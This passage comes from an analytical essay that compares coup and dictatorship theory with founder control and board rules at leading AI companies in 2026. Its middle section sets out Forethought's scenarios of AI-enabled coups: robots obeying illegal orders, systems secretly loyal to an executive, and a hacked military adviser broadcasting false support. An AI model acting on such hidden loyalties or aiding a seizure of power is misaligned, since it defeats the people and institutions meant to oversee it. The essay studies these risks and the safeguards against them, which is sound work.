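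It is also unclear how much of the staff's support was personal loyalty. Employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the company collapsed. If they were mainly protecting their shares, they might not defend Altman in a dispute that left the company's value intact.

### One theory for chief executives and dictators

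In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith apply one theory to chief executives and dictators. They argue that every leader depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power, drawn from a larger pool of people who could replace them. At a listed company, the shareholders make up the pool, and the coalition usually consists of directors, senior managers and perhaps a few large investors. One of their examples is Hewlett-Packard, whose directors dismissed Carly Fiorina in 2005 after years of conflict over strategy and control of the board.

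A simplified version of the theory shows why the size of both groups matters. Suppose a leader needs *W* supporters from a pool of *S* people and divides rewards worth *R* equally among them. Each supporter receives *R*/*W*. If one of them helps a challenger to win, the challenger can then choose any *W* people from the pool, so the defector's chance of a place is *W*/*S*. His expected reward is:

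(*W*/*S*) × (*R*/*W*) = *R*/*S*

A supporter who stays loyal can therefore expect *S*/*W* times as much as one who defects. A dictator who needs 50 supporters from a pool of 50,000 can offer them 1,000 times what they would expect from a challenger. In a junta where any six of ten officers can choose the leader, loyal officers can expect less than twice as much as defectors, which helps explain why juntas replace their leaders so often.

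OpenAI's board was closer to a junta, because four of its six directors could dismiss the chief executive. The independent directors held no shares in the company, so Altman also had less to offer them than most chief executives would.

A director who fails to remove a chief executive loses much less than an officer in a junta whose coup fails. The colonel, who would gain 100 by succeeding and lose 150 by failing, needed a 60 per cent chance of success. A director who would also gain 100 but lose only 25 needs a chance of 25/125, or 20 per cent. Failed attempts to remove a chief executive should therefore be fairly common, and they are weaker evidence of the leader's strength than a failed coup is.

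The theory can also explain why Altman returned. The staff had no votes, but nobody could have replaced 747 specialists in a week, so they belonged to the coalition in practice. This explanation is easy to give afterwards, so to avoid circularity a researcher would have to identify the essential people before the dispute, for instance by estimating how long the company could operate without them.

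### The argument that AI could enable a coup

Sam Altman testified that, from the start, OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at most tasks (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said that Elon Musk had at first wanted total control of a for-profit OpenAI and had promised to reduce it later. Altman doubted the promise because he had seen that founders rarely give up power over a successful company (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Altman was testifying against a rival, but his doubt resembles that of a dictator's allies, who also have no court to enforce the leader's promises.

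Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed argument that such control could threaten a state. Its premise is that AI will surpass the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and will control robots that can replace soldiers. According to the paper, many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. Davidson and his colleagues considered it likely enough to be worth studying, and stressed that the danger depended on systems far more capable than those of April 2025.

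Davidson and colleagues' next premise is that rulers have always needed other people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this limit in three ways.

AI systems that replace employees or soldiers could be loyal to one person. Leaders benefit from obedient systems and often have the authority to demand them. It is also hard to specify when a system should disobey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurries to deploy robots during a crisis with a rival power. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots may then obey an illegal order to seize the capital.

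An AI system could also appear to serve the government while being secretly loyal to someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that building such a loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because it would take a great deal of technical work. They expect this to become easier if AI takes over the research and few people remain to see what it is doing. One compromised system could then help to build others, including some that armies might buy.

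Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs may leave only one or two companies able to build the most advanced AI, and a company that uses AI to speed up its research could pull far ahead of its rivals. Inside a company, executives might restrict dangerous abilities for good reasons but exempt themselves. If AI replaces most of the researchers, fewer people will know what the newest systems can do.

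A coup would not require all of these conditions. A president with openly loyal military robots would not need hidden loyalties, and someone with exclusive access to advanced weapons research might secretly build an armed force without infiltrating the state's military. But the conditions can reinforce one another, because someone could use openly loyal systems inside a company to create hidden loyalties elsewhere.

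Despite its title, much of *AI-Enabled Coups* concerns events that Powell and Thyne would leave out of their data.

| Event | Would it count as a coup attempt? |
|---|---|
| Directors dismiss a company's chief executive | No, because the act is legal and the target does not lead a state |
| A company's head uses AI to overthrow the government | No, unless he holds a position in the state or state insiders lead the attempt |
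| A president uses AI to abolish the legislature | No, because he is already the executive, so it is a self-coup |
| Officers use AI to overthrow the government | Yes |

A country's low coup rate would therefore do little to reassure people there who worry about the head of an AI company, because coup statistics were never meant to cover him.

### Coups as coordination

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* helps explain why it matters how many people must cooperate in a coup. It draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers usually cannot tell whether an attempt will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. They therefore tend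 to join whichever side they expect to win. Singh found that success was strongly associated with the ability to project control, for example by capturing the main broadcasting station and announcing that the plotters have already won.

A simple example shows how expectations can protect a government. Suppose an officer loses 100 if he ends up on the losing side, and breaking his oath costs him another 30 whoever wins. Let *x* be the chance that the coup succeeds. Joining costs him 30 + 100(1 − *x*) on average, and staying loyal costs him 100*x*. He joins only if:

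100*x* > 30 + 100(1 − *x*), or *x* > 0.65

In an established democracy, officers expect one another to obey the government, so each puts *x* near zero and stays loyal. In a country with frequent coups, an early broadcast might convince enough officers that *x* is above 65 per cent, and the coup would then succeed because they expected it to.

Military AI could weaken this protection. Suppose ten units guard a capital and a plotter needs six of them. If every unit has a human commander, he has to persuade six people who are watching one another. If five units consist of robots that obey him, he has to persuade only one commander, who can see that half the force has already moved. Automating half the units could therefore remove much more than half of the difficulty.

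Plotters might also use AI to change what officers believe. In another Forethought scenario, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a group of officers hacks it to send everyone the message that the coup has broad support. The hacked adviser would work like a captured radio station, except that each officer would get the message from a source he normally trusted.

But the same example shows how automation could make coups harder. If the five robot units refuse every illegal order, a plotter who wins over all five human commanders is still one unit short. The danger depends on whose orders the robots follow. A country could in principle become safer by replacing soldiers who might join a coup with robots that would not.

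Davidson and colleagues also attribute the safety of mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal and expect others to do the same. If they are right, coups are rare in these countries partly because their armies consist of people, and the low rates would be a poor guide to the risk in a heavily automated army. Some other protections might survive, such as the ability of foreign governments to refuse to recognize the new rulers. Civil servants and strikers would have less power if AI could do their work.

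### Objections and replies

The argument assumes that armed forces would hand decisive weapons to systems they could not trust, although officers have strong reasons to be careful. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition between countries could force them to hurry, and that a coup may need only a small part of the armed forces. The point about numbers has historical support, since a few battalions have often been enough. The point about competition is more speculative, because an army that fears losing a war also has reason to fear weapons that could turn on its own government.

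Rivals might also stop a company's head from acting alone. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if many others had equally capable AI. Its argument is therefore strongest if one company or government agency has a large lead. Several companies of similar strength would make the hidden-loyalty scenario less likely, because each would have tools good enough to inspect the others' systems. They would offer less protection against a head of state who could lawfully demand access to all their systems.

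Employees could refuse to help with a coup, and the revolt at OpenAI shows how much power they can have. However, those employees used it to restore a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove. Staff can protect a leader from oversight as well as restrain him, but only while the company needs them.

The share of a company's work that AI does is an imperfect measure of how much its head needs his staff. Suppose AI writes 90 per cent of the code, but 30 engineers still have to approve changes and keep the computers running. If all 30 refuse to help, the company stops. But if the head could replace them within a day, their refusal would hardly matter, even if they normally did half the work. To judge his dependence, researchers would need to know which tasks he could not complete without his staff.

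A determined leader might remove any safeguards. Forethought concedes this but argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would not try without an easy chance. Its proposals include training AI systems to follow the law, having independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several companies, and preventing any one person from commanding enough of it for a coup. Dictators also divide their armed forces to prevent coups, although they do so to protect themselves rather than a constitution.

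Forethought's conclusion depends on several uncertain steps, and its scenarios illustrate those steps without showing that they are likely. If five steps were each 50 per cent likely and independent, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. The steps are probably not independent, since very capable AI would make most of the later ones easier, and having several routes to power raises the overall chance. The argument is a good reason to take precautions, but it does not give a rate to compare with the coup rates of existing regimes.

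### Self-coups and the people they require

A head of state who used AI to escape legal limits would be carrying out a self-coup. One count lists 148 self-coup attempts from 1946 to early 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Dividing these by Zhu's country-years, which cover a slightly different period, gives about 1.8 attempts per 100 country-years outside democracies and 0.7 in them. The rate outside democracies was therefore about two and a half times as high, roughly the same ratio as for coup attempts, so democracy seems to offer similar protection against both. However, these figures mix old democracies with new ones.

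A president who attempts a self-coup already commands the armed forces, but he still needs them to obey. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress with the army's support, and he stayed in power until 2000. When President Pedro Castillo tried to dissolve Congress in December 2022, the army and police refused to support him. Congress voted him out within hours, and the police arrested him the same day.

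In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and the troops withdrew. Machines that prioritized the president's orders could have kept the lawmakers out. Self-coups like Yoon's attempt are a more direct precedent for Forethought's scenarios than most military coups, because the leader already has lawful authority to give orders and lacks only people who will follow an unlawful one.

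### Elected leaders who dominate their parties

An elected leader's own party can also stop him. In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright examine parties, often founded by their leader, that exist mainly to advance his career. They find that democracy is more likely to erode when such a party supports the leader in office. Its senior members usually owe their positions to him and have little standing without him, so they have less reason to resist when he attacks the courts or the legislature.

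Yoon did not dominate his party in this way. Its leader, Han Dong-hoon, publicly opposed martial law, and 18 of its lawmakers joined the vote to end it. In El Salvador, by contrast, President Nayib Bukele founded the party New Ideas, which won a large majority in February 2021. On 1 May, its first day in session, the new legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional court and the attorney general. The replacement judges later allowed Bukele to run for a second consecutive term, which earlier rulings had forbidden.

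Bukele's party already controlled the legislature, so he did not need soldiers to close it. In a similar scenario from Forethought, a president uses exclusive access to AI to win large majorities and weaken his opponents before he dissolves the legislature. By then there may be nobody left in office who would resist him, and most of what he did to get there may have been legal.

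## Founder control and weak internal rules at AI companies

Bukele did not need soldiers once his party controlled the legislature, and a company's founder can also secure his position lawfully, usually by holding shares that carry extra votes. A company is founder-dominated if its founder can in practice appoint, overrule or outlast its board. Five leading AI developers (Meta, SpaceX, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic) fit this description to very different degrees. Two of them rewrote their rules when they sold shares to the public in 2026.

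### Who can remove whom

Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, and holds about 60 per cent of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The board could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace the directors. His control grew partly because other early investors, who also held ten-vote shares when Facebook listed in 2012, sold their shares, according to *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026).

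Elon Musk has an even firmer hold on SpaceX, the rocket company that bought his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. He is chairman and chief executive, and only holders of Class B shares can remove him from either post, according to the company filing quoted by Wang and Binnie. These shares carry ten votes each, so in effect Musk would have to vote himself out. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* put his share of the votes at roughly 85 per cent before the listing. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that the provision was uncommon. Normally the board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder has to replace the board to get his way. Meta's directors could therefore at least force Zuckerberg into a public fight by dismissing him, an option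 SpaceX's directors don't have with Musk.

The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, control the business but do not manage it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes, and neither has a majority alone. In 2019 Page handed the job of chief executive to Sundar Pichai, who has no voting control. The board can dismiss Pichai, and Page and Brin can replace the board if they agree.

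No founder has voting control at OpenAI. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and replace all of the business's directors. Directors whom Sam Altman did not appoint can therefore remove him as chief executive. But when the new structure began, the two boards had mostly the same members, including Altman, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

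Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. An independent trust and the founders share control of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board, and its trustees should have no financial interest in the company. The founders own Founder LLC, a separate entity whose single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. When trading began on 19 November 2026, the trust's share elected four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

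Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so any four of the seven can direct it. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Together, the founders also hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would not reduce the votes of the Class F share.

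NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its four directors to dismiss him or replace them with people who would. On paper, Amodei is therefore much easier to remove than Musk or Zuckerberg.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on a narrow set of issues. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used to restore Altman in November 2023.

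A vacant board seat can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post from early October (loops, 2026), reports that one of the four board seats that the trust fills had been empty since May 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had lost its majority without anyone breaking a rule. Amodei presumably could not have cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would have left him in office anyway.

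The listing gave Anthropic's founders more power relative to its other shareholders. Previously, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The founders now have the decisive vote on all three. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra votes.

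### The personalism indicators in company terms

Some of the personalism index's eight indicators apply well to companies. A founder who elects the board resembles a ruler who appoints his party's executive committee, and a board that never overrules the founder resembles a committee that merely approves the ruler's decisions. The index has no indicator for changing the rules, but a founder who can amend the company's charter has the same advantage as a dictator who can repeal a term limit.

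Other indicators are less useful for companies. A dictator who promotes loyal officers takes over decisions that the army would otherwise make. But every chief executive appoints senior managers, so control over appointments does not distinguish one from another. It would be more useful to know whether managers lose their jobs for disagreeing with the founder, but outsiders can rarely find out why someone left.

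Control of security staff could matter a great deal at an AI company because they protect the files that contain its models and may also monitor employees. A founder who directed them personally could learn of opposition early. Companies publish little about who directs their security staff. Corporate guards have no power to arrest a director, so the comparison with a dictator's secret police is weak.

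Two of the indicators, a private armed force and the jailing or killing of rivals, have no counterpart at AI companies. A third, the creation of a new party to support the leader, has only a loose counterpart in Anthropic's Founder LLC, which exists to keep the founders in control but has no other members and offers no careers.

The table compares the companies on the points that outsiders can check.

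| Company | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who decides most changes to the rules | Effect of a 2026 listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which he can replace | Zuckerberg | None |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Musk | In effect, only Musk | Musk | Outsiders bought shares, but Musk kept control |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which they can replace | Page and Brin, if they agree | None |
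| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board of the business | The two boards, within commitments to state officials | None by early October |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors, and the founders control the vote on three | The board | The founders on general matters, but not on the trust's seats | The founders gained 50.1 per cent of general votes |

Combining these entries into a single score would be misleading. The founders of Anthropic and Alphabet have to agree among themselves before they can use their votes, while Musk and Zuckerberg do not, and nobody knows how much weight to give that difference. Formal rules may also matter less than habit, since a board that can dismiss the chief executive but has always deferred to him does little to constrain him.

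### Whether the rules have bound anyone

Meng's test of whether an institution really constrains a dictator also works for companies. The best evidence of constraint would be a case where a rule stopped the leader from doing something he wanted.

Anthropic's pledge to pause fails this test. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop development if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. A new version of the policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

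There is a serious argument for the change, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a pledge to pause is only needed when pausing would hurt the company, and strong competition is the main reason it would. Also, nobody outside the company had the right to enforce the pledge, and the people it was supposed to restrain could rewrite it, much as Xi Jinping's allies could repeal China's presidential term limit.

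In September 2026, Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the whole industry should slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his claim that an extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of development, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing also treats slowing down as something the industry has to do together.

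Embedded evaluators could help with one of the problems that Boix and Svolik identified in dictatorships, where a ruler's allies cannot see whether he is keeping his word. But their warnings are useful only to people who can act on them. An evaluator at Anthropic could warn directors whom Amodei did not choose, while at a company like SpaceX the same warning would go to directors who depend on the founder. The evaluators' usefulness also depends heavily on whether they may publish their findings without permission and who can end their contracts. The commitments are too recent to know whether they would survive a serious disagreement.

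On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei made a broader promise that the company would pace its training and deployment of AI for as long as it took to be confident of safety, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors can sue over false statements, but a general promise to take care is hard to enforce this way. If Anthropic later delays a profitable model, the delay will not prove that its rules are binding if Amodei wanted it. A delay that the trust's directors imposed over his opposition would be much stronger evidence, but no such case is publicly known.

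The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also depends on goodwill, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

The same promise restrains some leaders more than others. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), and the trust elected both to the board. A committee at Meta would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg can replace.

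Rules enforced from outside the company have a better record. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its non-profit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over the non-profit's assets and purpose. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. Other critics were also pressing OpenAI, so the attorneys general may not have been the only reason for the change. Still, OpenAI's leaders abandoned a plan they had publicly defended, and they could not amend the law that constrained them.

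A founder may sometimes be able to choose a more convenient state to enforce the company's rules. Wang and Binnie recount that Musk moved Tesla's legal home to Texas after a Delaware court voided his $56 billion pay package. SpaceX is also incorporated in Texas. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in late 2025, so the original ruling only delayed Musk's pay.

### The argument from resemblance

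Some people may argue from the political evidence that personalist dictatorships are prone to coups and that founder-dominated companies carry a similar risk because they share the features responsible.

It is unclear what risk the paper's argument would imply for AI companies. A coup removes a ruler, so if the argument applied to companies, it would predict frequent attempts to oust founders such as Musk and Zuckerberg. Those attempts might alarm shareholders, but the public would have little to fear from them, and they might even be a useful check on founders. The argument would not predict that a founder will use AI to seize a state.

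Personalist dictatorships do face a higher risk of coups on average, although juntas have an even higher coup rate and recent coups may account for much of the extra risk under personalist rule. The risk seems greatest while a ruler is taking power from colleagues who can still resist. Musk already has nearly complete control of SpaceX, so he most closely resembles a ruler who has finished taking power, and such rulers are fairly safe from coups.

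The claim about shared features is weaker still. An officer may join a coup because he fears that the ruler will jail or kill him, whereas a dismissed executive may lose income and reputation but usually keeps his freedom and often a large fortune. Neither a company's founder nor his challengers have military force to use against each other.

Employees can also leave. Consider again the director who would gain 100 by removing a chief executive and lose 25 by failing, and who therefore needed a 20 per cent chance of success. Suppose he could instead join a competitor, which he values at 30 more than staying. If *p* is his chance of success, he should attempt a removal only if:

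100*p* − 25(1 − *p*) > 30

This is the same as *p* > 55/125, or 44 per cent. With an easy exit, he needs more than twice the chance of success, even though failure is no worse for him than before. In practice, dissatisfied insiders often leave. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and started a competitor. About half of xAI's 12 original founders had left by February 2026, and none is known to have tried to remove Musk.

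Employees who leave may forfeit shares they have not yet earned. A lock-up, a period after a listing when existing owners cannot sell their shares freely, can also limit their access to the rest of their wealth, though it does not stop anyone from resigning. At Anthropic, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal.

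Courts remove another cause of coups because a manager, unlike a dictator's allies, can sue if the company breaks its promises to him. Courts can also punish a company whose shareholders are powerless. Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise the issue of children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. However, the payment came after years of complaints. Courts are good at compensating people for slow harm but would offer little protection against a sudden seizure of power.

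Finally, a founder's voting control is lawful, and investors know about it when they buy. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A dictator's colleagues seldom agreed to his dominance in this way. The public did not agree to a founder's control either, which is a reason to worry about what he does with his company, but not about a coup inside it.

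### What happens to founders

Evidence from start-ups counts against the argument from resemblance. If concentrated control provoked attempts at removal, the founders with the most control would lose their posts most often. Noam Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), which studied 212 American start-ups, found nearly the opposite. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led them to a stock listing. Most had not wanted to step down. Many had given investors shares and board seats in return for money, and so could no longer block their own removal.

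Even founders with extra votes can lose their posts when a company needs money. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber, the taxi-hailing company, in June 2017 after several large investors demanded it. Adam Neumann controlled most of the votes at WeWork, an office-rental company, but gave up the chief executive's post in September 2019 as its planned listing collapsed. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's terms, the people who could provide or withhold money belonged to the winning coalition whether or not they had the votes.

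AI companies need a lot of money. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its listing raised another $81.3 billion. Its commitments to buy or lease computing capacity and other infrastructure came to about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion was due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic can easily cover the first year but will need much more revenue or new financing to meet the rest. Amazon and Google supply it with computing power and each own stakes worth more than $100 billion, partly in non-voting shares. They may have more influence than their votes alone would give them, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

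Founder control has not discouraged investors. In 2025, 41 per cent of American stock listings had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Shares in technology companies that listed with more than one class since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

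These returns do not show that founder control makes companies perform better, because companies with several share classes may have been better prospects from the start. A founder whose company looks especially promising can insist on keeping control, since investors will accept his terms.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that such firms tended to be worth more when insiders owned a larger economic stake and less when insiders held more of the votes. A gap between votes and ownership was therefore a warning sign for investors. At Anthropic the founders have a majority of general votes with about a tenth of the shares, and the gap will widen as they give their equity away. The usual fear is that such insiders will enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense, but founders who have given away most of their shares would also lose less if the company put safety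 ahead of profit.

*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) found that companies with powerful chief executives had more variable share returns. It measured power partly by whether the chief executive had founded the company and how many of its top posts they held. The finding fits the idea that fewer people at these companies could stop a leader's best or worst decisions. A higher average return is therefore little reassurance against a rare and disastrous decision. Share prices also don't capture most of the harm a company might do to people who own none of its shares.

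### When nobody can remove the founder

A critic of founder control can accept all of these objections and still worry. If a founder is nearly impossible to remove, nobody inside the company can realistically fire him to stop him from misusing its AI. A founder who can replace any director or manager would also find it easier to obtain the obedient or exclusive AI systems described in Forethought's coup scenarios.

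The number of people who must agree may matter more than whether they are founders. If each founder independently had a 5 per cent chance of being willing to support a serious abuse of the company's power, the risk under a sole founder with full control would be 5 per cent. Requiring four of seven founders to agree would reduce it to about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000.

These numbers are invented, and it is generous to assume that the founders would decide independently. Anthropic's founders have worked together for years and chose one another as partners, and two of them are siblings. If all seven would make the same choice, having seven founders is no safer than having one. Their votes also decide shareholder questions, whereas a few people who run the computers might begin to abuse AI without a vote.

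The protection would also weaken as founders left. The Class F share survives as long as at least three of them remain in Founder LLC. If only three remain and each still has one vote, two people can direct 50.1 per cent of the general votes, and the risk in the example rises to about 0.7 per cent. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace most of the board at once.

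Founders can reply that their control protects the public from investors. A founder with enough votes can refuse to release a dangerous model even if shareholders who want faster growth demand it. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the founder's intentions, since the same votes would protect a founder who wanted to ignore his safety staff. The trust's majority on Anthropic's board partly addresses this problem because it can in principle restrain the founders without giving investors control, but SpaceX has no comparable body.

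A founder could not seize power through share votes alone while he still depended on engineers and suppliers and the state could arrest him. Founder control is therefore most dangerous at a company whose AI has replaced most of the people who might refuse an order.

### Divided authority and untested rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have a different weakness, because several bodies share authority and nobody is sure which would prevail in a serious dispute. They somewhat resemble mixed regimes in this respect, and their rules are as untested as a new democracy's. Anthropic said its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

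Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. In early October 2026, the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust was still not public, and neither was a voting agreement that the trust appears to be party to. The voting agreement might limit the trust's choice of directors, according to loops. People who do not know the terms cannot judge how independent the trust is. If a chief executive and a board read the same rules differently, they are also more likely to get into a fight that each expects to win.

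The comparison between states and companies is weaker once a dispute begins. An army that steps in to settle a disputed election can take power for itself. A dispute over a company's board goes to court, where the judges have no wish to run the company. Both sides will normally obey the ruling because the state can enforce it. But a legal right may not be enough. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

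Such a company is therefore more likely to suffer a damaging leadership struggle than anything resembling a military coup. That struggle can still change who holds power. If Anthropic's trust tried to dismiss Amodei and failed, its directors might resign or become more cautious, and he could become harder to remove, as dictators often do after surviving a coup.

The same division of authority makes it harder for the head of the company to misuse its AI, since he cannot be sure that the directors will support him or keep him in office. SpaceX's leadership, by contrast, is much more secure, and its board could not dismiss Musk for giving a dangerous order.
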